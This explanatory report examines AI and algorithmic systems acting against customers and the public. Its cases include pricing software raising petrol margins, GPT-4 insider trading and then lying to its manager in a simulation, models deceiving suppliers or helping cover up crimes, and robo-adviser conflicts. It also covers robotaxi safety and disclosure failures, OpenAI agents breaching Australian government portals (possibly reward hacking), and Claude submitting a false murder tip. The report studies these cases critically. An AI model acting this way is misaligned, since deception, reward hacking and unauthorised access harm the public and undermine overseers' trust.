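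In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection to the word is fair, and it matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't affect the finding that the programs' profits were higher than competition would allow.

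### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred the dates from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might also adopt software because its margins were already changing, so the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station.

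Assad and colleagues found in a 2020 working paper that margins rose by 9% after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did.

This pattern is consistent with the software having weakened competition. Better judgement of what drivers will pay would not easily explain it, since a station without competitors should have gained from that too. The researchers couldn't establish how the software might have weakened competition, because they saw prices rather than the programs that set them, and they had no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any station or software company.

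### Insider trading in a simulation

A language model can also find an illegal way to profit in the situation its operator describes. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration that the safety company Apollo Research presented at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 played Alpha, an investment manager for a fictional company in financial trouble. Alpha received a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a warning that management would not approve of trading on it.

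Alpha at first declined to trade. After further messages saying that the company might not survive and that everyone was counting on Alpha, it wrote that the risk of doing nothing seemed to outweigh the risk of insider trading, and it bought the shares. It told its manager that it had relied on market information and internal discussion. When she asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it denied it.

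No instruction told the model to lie, but the experiment gave it a role and a goal and put it under pressure. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that the experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. Changing the instructions also changed how often it made the trade. These are good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions about the model's motives, but they are less reassuring for a bank's customers, because real operators also give systems roles, profit targets and pressing deadlines.

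In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven open models under instructions that ranged from ethical to ruthless. Models working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and kept up the deception under questioning in 31.0% of all runs. For teams of three, in which one model gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third decided, the figures were 68.2% and 62.2%. Both groups therefore hid the reason in about nine in ten of the runs in which they made the trade, so teamwork mainly made the trade itself more likely.

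Training on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, cut the teams' rate of illegal trades from 68% to 37%. In another method, a small model trained for honesty guided a larger one word by word. Under the most severe pressure, with ethical instructions, this method reduced sustained deception by teams from 80% to 3%. The improvement is large, but it comes from a single scenario.

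In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, and 12 went along with covering up crimes in at least half of the trials. The four that resisted included Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the older models, so resistance does not depend only on how recent a model is.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave each model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its earlier games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it refused refunds to customers and invented price quotes to bargain with suppliers. In one run it paid $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00.

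GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model in the comparison and never lied, so high profits didn't require deception.

### Advice that pays the adviser

A robo-adviser asks a customer about their goals and tolerance for risk, then recommends or buys investments. It has a conflict of interest if its operator earns more from some of those investments than from others. This conflict can be expensive for the customer. Suppose two funds both return 5% a year before fees, but one charges 0.2% and the other 0.9%. After 20 years, $10,000 grows to about $25,500 in the cheaper fund and $22,300 in the more expensive one.

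An operator can steer customers by instructing its AI system to favour a more expensive fund. This can also happen without an instruction if the operator trains the system on revenue and it learns which recommendations bring in more. Even the choice of questions can steer customers, as in the synthetic case in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. A chatbot might ask whether a customer wants monthly income because the more expensive fund pays it, and never mention fees.

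Human advisers have conflicts of interest too, but they may belong to professional bodies that can punish them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2024) notes that developers of language models face no similar oversight, and calls for more openness about the incentives behind recommendations.

*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models in finance, has a category for harm to customers' interests, which includes failing to put the client's interests above one's own or an employer's. But a test of the model alone can miss steering that comes from the operator's instructions or fees. The closest direct evidence of such steering is the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where shopping assistants promoted sponsored books when told to persuade. The size of that effect may not carry over to pensions.

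A researcher with access to the operator's settings could test an AI financial adviser by showing it the same customer many times and changing only which fund pays the operator more. If its recommendations shift toward whichever fund pays more, the adviser is serving the operator.

### The withdrawn American rule

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule aimed to stop brokers and investment advisers from using the technology to influence investors for the firm's benefit and to the investor's detriment. Firms would have had to eliminate conflicts that put their own interests first, or neutralise the effects, and telling customers about a conflict would not have been enough.

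The proposal covered far more than AI. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* cites a definition that extended to any algorithm, model, correlation matrix or similar method, which could include fairly ordinary financial software. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected that the compliance burdens were broad and prescriptive and might discourage innovation. The objection to the definition has some merit, but the SEC could have addressed it by narrowing the definition instead of abandoning the rule.

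The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others. Any future action would need a new proposal, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). The withdrawal dropped a proposed requirement for firms to look for conflicts of interest in their technology. It didn't make self-serving advice lawful, because American brokers and advisers still have general duties to act in their customers' best interests.

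Britain and the European Union also rely mainly on general duties. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use. EU investment law requires firms to act in clients' best interests and to prevent or manage conflicts. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but doesn't list investment advice among them. A firm can't easily escape general duties by relabelling its software. But somebody still has to discover that the software favoured the firm, and a customer who sees only the recommendation would struggle to do that.

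### Could a system learn to profit from a crash?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) suggested that a trading system might learn that market stress gives it more chances to make money, and then act to make stress more likely. The Q-learning formula shows how this could happen. If turbulent markets are profitable for the system, situations that lead to turbulence and trades that bring those situations about both get a high Q. The system could learn this without any concept of a crash. But its trades would have to be large enough to move the market, or many similar systems would have to trade in the same direction.

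The Bank was warning about something that could happen and had not seen it happen. Dou and colleagues' simulation makes it more plausible that trading programs could learn harmful strategies without being instructed to, but the simulated programs learned to be cautious, which is very different from provoking a panic.

The Bank's later work has concentrated on other dangers. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said its tests would focus on "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Herding means that many systems sell at the same time and deepen a fall in prices, which can happen even if all of them lose money. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* that by July the Bank was warning about investors' heavy bets on AI and about cyberattacks on banks.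 A parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical financial suppliers before the end of 2026.

### Harm that customers cannot see

Suppose a petrol station earned eight cents a litre before it and its only nearby competitor adopted pricing software. A 28% increase in that margin would add about €1.10 to the cost of 50 litres. Drivers would have no way of knowing this, because petrol prices change often and the competitor charges much the same. Investors in the more expensive fund would also find their loss hard to notice, because their money would still grow and their statements wouldn't show what the cheaper fund would have earned.

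Customers don't lose trust over harm they don't know about. High trust in a bank or adviser is therefore weak evidence that its software treats them well, because the better the software hides what it costs customers, the fewer complaints it will attract.

Outsiders can expose hidden behaviour. Fortune (2025) reports that the grocery delivery company Instacart decided to end a programme that showed some customers different prices for the same item, after Consumer Reports found that nearly 75% of the items it tested had more than one price. Individual shoppers could hardly have discovered this, because each saw only one price. The case doesn't establish that shoppers trusted Instacart less or paid more on average, but the company evidently thought the programme wasn't worth keeping once people knew about it.

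Discovering a conflict of interest late may do more damage than an early complaint would have. In the example above, an investor who learns after 20 years that the adviser favoured funds that paid its operator has lost about $3,200 and has reason to doubt every other recommendation from those years. Disclosing the conflict at the outset would have given the investor a chance to compare fees, whatever the effect on their trust in the adviser.

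## What is at stake in transport?

Drivers constantly balance caution against progress, and in a driverless car the operator's engineers make much of that choice in advance. Software that waits less at crossings or squeezes past stopped vans finishes more trips and pleases passengers, while pedestrians and other drivers bear any extra risk. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has openly made such a choice. The best-known incidents, though, were mostly mistakes by the vehicles, and the stronger evidence of self-serving conduct is what the companies did afterwards.

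### Assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to drive so politely that people hated being stuck behind them. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has since tried to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told her this was necessary to expand in San Francisco. One regular passenger now takes the cars downtown, a trip she used to avoid because they got stuck. A pedestrian disliked it when a car started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front bumper.

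Waymo defends its cars' more assertive driving by arguing that timid cars disrupt traffic and that the rules sometimes conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't block the road, so the cars now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck. A Waymo manager also argued that assertive cars are more predictable and therefore safer, according to SFist (2025), which had not seen the company's data. If so, other road users gain too and the change isn't self-serving. Checking this would require pedestrian injury and near-miss rates from before and after each software update, because a fleet-wide average could hide a change in who bears the risk.

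### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In a letter dated November 20, 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed 19 stopped buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

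Waymo explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Engineers had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and its remedy stopped the software from putting getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying still while the lights were flashing.

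Engineers had deliberately built in a trade-off, and a faulty prediction triggered it at the wrong moment. The trade-off was meant to benefit the bus, so this is a poor example of a system serving itself or its operator.

Waymo's response to the district is harder to defend, because the company kept its morning and afternoon fares while schoolchildren bore any remaining risk. Austin ISD had demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until Waymo fixed the problem. A district spokesperson said that the company "refused to cease operations" in those hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

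Waymo argued that it should carry on because no collisions had occurred and its cars did better around buses than people, who commit more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. The raw counts can't establish that its cars did better. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would reach 54 in a 36-week school year, or about 0.5% of the human total. Its cars were better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about one in 200 encounters with stopped buses.

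Waymo's candour is also in question. The district complained that five violations came after Waymo assured it, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. By Waymo's own chronology, the company began installing the update that day and finished on November 17. Some of the five may have involved cars that didn't have it yet, but that wouldn't explain why Waymo said the updates were already in place.

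The update seems to have helped but not solved the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026. That is four more in nine weeks, including holidays, compared with 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software had behaved cautiously and the worker made the mistake, but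 Waymo had designed the process that let one wrong answer send the car forward.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations it had identified came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix was therefore incomplete, but this does not show that violations became more frequent, since the faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and nearly a year had passed since. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

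### A collision near a school

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed between two vehicles, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Her injuries were minor.

Waymo announced that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model showed an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison measures how quickly the car reacted but takes the 17 mph as given, though choosing a speed outside a school at drop-off time involves a trade-off between caution and progress. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253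 is 15.9. On Waymo's figures, a car travelling just over 1 mph slower would have stopped before reaching her.

That is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and it doesn't show that 17 mph was unreasonable. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including how fast they drive. That is the right thing to examine if the issue is a trade-off rather than a malfunction.

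### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath and misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

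Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, and nothing suggests that the manoeuvre served Cruise's interests. As with the school buses, the software misread the situation and applied a rule meant to keep traffic moving. Cruise told NHTSA that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California regulators. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video in each meeting and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud.

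| Audience | What Cruise disclosed in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire departments | Played the full video several times on October 3 and answered questions about the dragging |
| NHTSA | Did not mention the dragging in a meeting where the video failed to play properly; sent the video that day, but left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Did not mention the dragging on October 3; probably tried to play the full video, but with connection problems |
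| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | Did not mention the dragging by phone on October 3; sent the video on October 19 with a written account that still omitted it |
| Reporters | Showed a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and never corrected the impression |

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, after learning of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, according to Fortune (2024). The utilities commission had already approved a $112,500 settlement. That November, federal prosecutors fined Cruise another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To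 Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

The car seriously injured one person, and the accident revealed a fault that engineers could correct. The three payments, all penalties or settlements over Cruise's reporting, came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum beside the billions GM had spent on the venture. Losing permission to operate in its main market did Cruise far more damage. But the DMV objected both to Cruise's silence and to the danger its cars posed, so an honest Cruise might have lost the permit anyway. Nor is it clear that honesty would have saved the business, given GM's stated reasons for closing it.

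Quinn Emanuel's report, finished in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two are hard to reconcile, which is a reason for caution about inquiries that companies commission into themselves.

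Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, had raised such doubts when the report came out. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included GM and that its report left out GM's own discussions. He thought the worst part was that Cruise had knowingly left the public with a false account. He also objected to Cruise's talk of rebuilding trust, which implied that the company had once earned that trust. He thought Cruise should have been asking how to become trustworthy.

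### Tesla's missing crash data

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but relies on a human driver to watch the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee's Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible for the crash and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name Autopilot misled drivers. If so, Tesla gained sales from drivers' overconfidence, which put others on the road at risk. Tesla responded that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator,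 and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The two sides also fought over evidence. The car had recorded data and video in the seconds before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having this material until the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it. The company then said it had made an honest mistake in thinking the data wasn't there. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding or losing key evidence. The jury held Tesla liable for the product and its warnings but made no separate finding that the company had concealed the data, so the dispute over its honesty remains open. Either way, the families got the data only because they could pay an expert to look for it.

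Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July, when U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lawyers asked the appeals court to throw out the whole award, objecting that it would create a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation, which backs the appeal, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages make no sense when the jury blamed mainly the driver. That is a fair challenge to the size of the award, but a driver's recklessness doesn't rule out misconduct by the manufacturer.

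### Did these events move public trust?

In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and by that spring the share had risen to 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018).

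Later figures come from Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| AAA survey | Afraid | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | Three months before the Uber death |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Soon after the Uber death |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Months before the Cruise crash |
| 2024 | 66% | Months after the Cruise crash |
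| January 2025 | 61% | After Cruise's penalties and closure |

Fear rose by ten points in 2018, which fits the idea that a death frightened people. But it had fallen by 15 points the year before, and it rose by 13 points in the year before the Cruise crash, so it also swings widely at other times. After the Cruise crash and the revelations about it, fear barely changed, falling from 68% to 66%. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of around four points. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025.

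These surveys therefore provide no evidence that Cruise's lack of candour made Americans more afraid of driverless cars. But they are a weak test, because AAA asked about fear of riding in the cars, while the scandal was about whether a company told the truth. People could have stopped trusting Cruise without changing their answer. A yearly survey would also miss a drop in trust that lasted only a few weeks.

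For 2026 there are only single surveys, not comparable ones from before and after an incident. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. Pew ran the survey in February, weeks after the Santa Monica collision, but a single survey can't show whether the collision affected the results. Of people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Experience may reassure people, but those who were already comfortable are also more likely to take a ride. In Britain, which has had no case like Cruise, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains and metros?* found that 73% were uneasy about driverless cars, so much of the distrust evidently doesn't depend on local misconduct.

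### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The institute is independent of Waymo, so its finding adds weight to the company's own studies. One of these, by six Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles, according to The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans*. Waymo has also reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse.

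Such comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the two groups match. Human drivers don't report every crash, which makes them look safer than they are. But human averages also include motorways, bad weather and old cars, and a driverless service may avoid all three. Researchers therefore have to adjust for where and how the miles were driven.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven about 100 million driverless miles by late 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would have about a 30% chance of covering that distance without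 a death.

Crash rates also can't show whether a car puts other people at risk to make faster progress. A fleet that has 32 crashes where human drivers would have had 100 could still, in principle, hit more pedestrians than they would have. Waymo's researchers do report large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, which counts against that possibility. But a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted in the crash rate, even if it endangered a child.

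### Reporting rules and the duty of candour

An order NHTSA issued in June 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. At first, companies had to report serious crashes within a day and update the report after ten days. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, and companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only qualifying consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if property damage exceeds $1,000.

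A longer deadline gives companies time to get the facts right, but it wouldn't have prevented Cruise's omissions. Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed its one-day report and still left it out of the ten-day report. The changes also affect research, because a rise or fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect only the new thresholds.

The order's larger gap is that it covers only crashes. None of Waymo's school bus violations was a crash, and in Austin the public learned of them because the school district had cameras on its buses. In the poll that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety commissioned, 78% of Americans supported making companies report both crashes and incidents to the government. The group campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

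Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses candour more directly. A company that wants to put a self-driving vehicle on the road must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. It commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it should have provided. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can be personally liable. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

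Under rules like these, Cruise could hardly have relied on showing a video without explaining it, since leaving out a material fact can itself be an offence. Its misleading account to reporters would probably still fall outside this offence, which concerns information for the authorities. The act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a vehicle can drive itself when it can't, which is close to the complaint about Tesla's use of "Autopilot".

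The act also requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver's safety record, the usual benchmark in crash studies, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody knows yet how well the British rules work, because the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

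## What happens when AI misbehaves towards government and citizens?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into government systems without permission and submitted forms they should not have sent. Nobody has shown that these incidents harmed an individual citizen. Systems that government agencies adopted have done far more damage, wrongly accusing hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. In most of those people's cases, the software was much simpler than today's AI.

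### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company sets its models many such questions during training and evaluation, and expects them to use published statistics. The agent had trouble finding the figures and then gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). This website has figures on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the scheme.

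The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the service. It accessed no patient records, according to OpenAI's review. Australian officials said the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, which conflicts with the officials' account.

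The agent that hacked an Australian government website was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's products. Like the break-in at Hugging Face, the hack came from training and testing, not from a product people use. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

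OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained configuration details and logs but no individual's crime record. At Victoria's health department, agents obtained settings and aggregate survey results, and it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they did download appears to have been public.

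Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI judged that the institute's case did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". That judgment focuses on what the agents obtained. A criterion based on what they attempted would have covered the case, and would be more useful for judging how future agents might behave.

The Medicare breach may have been reward hacking, if the agent was rewarded in training for giving the right figure but not for honestly reporting that the figure wasn't available. Services Australia gained nothing from the agent's success and had to investigate the breach.

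### Who knew, and when

Much of the public anger was about the delay in telling the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November after a senator asked for them. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
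| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |
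| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure becomes public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to re-examine billions of past training and evaluation runs. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

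OpenAI said it waited another month so that it could give the government a full account, but the account it gave was incomplete. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said in a public statement that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Services Australia could have used an earlier warning, even a partial one, to secure the portal.

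ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese also called the way OpenAI notified the government unacceptable. The mailbox was a reasonable place for an outside researcher to report a weakness in the agency's website, but OpenAI's own agent had already used the weakness to get in. An email about a "security vulnerability" made the intrusion look like routine technical advice.

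The government was slow to respond too. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and staff began validating the report only after the weekend. They confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day, but the news didn't reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute until the ninth. Some of the delay was for sensible checks, since a public tip line is likely to receive false alarms. But the four days after confirmation are harder to excuse, because the sender had offered to brief the agency and provide evidence.

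The public learned of the breach about five days later. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. OpenAI caused most of the delay, since 83 of the 97 days passed before it told anyone in government. But the officials who criticised its slowness had also been managing the timing of the news.

### The promise to rebuild trust

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response, and promised to "rebuild trust with the Australian people". It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and paused tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also offered the affected agencies support, money for cyber defence from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force with independent experts.

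Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for further breaches.

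There is some evidence that OpenAI changed its practice. In the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. The alert is stronger evidence of change than the apology, although it also revealed another intrusion.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to repair its relationship with Australia because it is involved in building a massive data centre on the outskirts of Sydney (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*). The apology may still be sincere, but this interest is a reason to judge the company by how quickly it reports future incidents. Australia has since announced plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety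 regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company's search of its transcripts had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Three days later, the company disclosed that its models had misused government websites in the United States.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

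The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the department found no unauthorised access to its systems. Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5, but this incident, too, came from the company's own automated testing and involved no customer.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after finding the tip, compared with at least 29 days for OpenAI in the Medicare case. But Anthropic had taken 72 days to find it, so the police learned of it 81 days after the event, almost the same as Services Australia's 83. A rule requiring prompt notice after discovery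 would have shortened the Australian delay much more than the one in Philadelphia, where the main problem was a lack of monitoring.

Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said this view might change. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, so the people who wrote them share responsibility.

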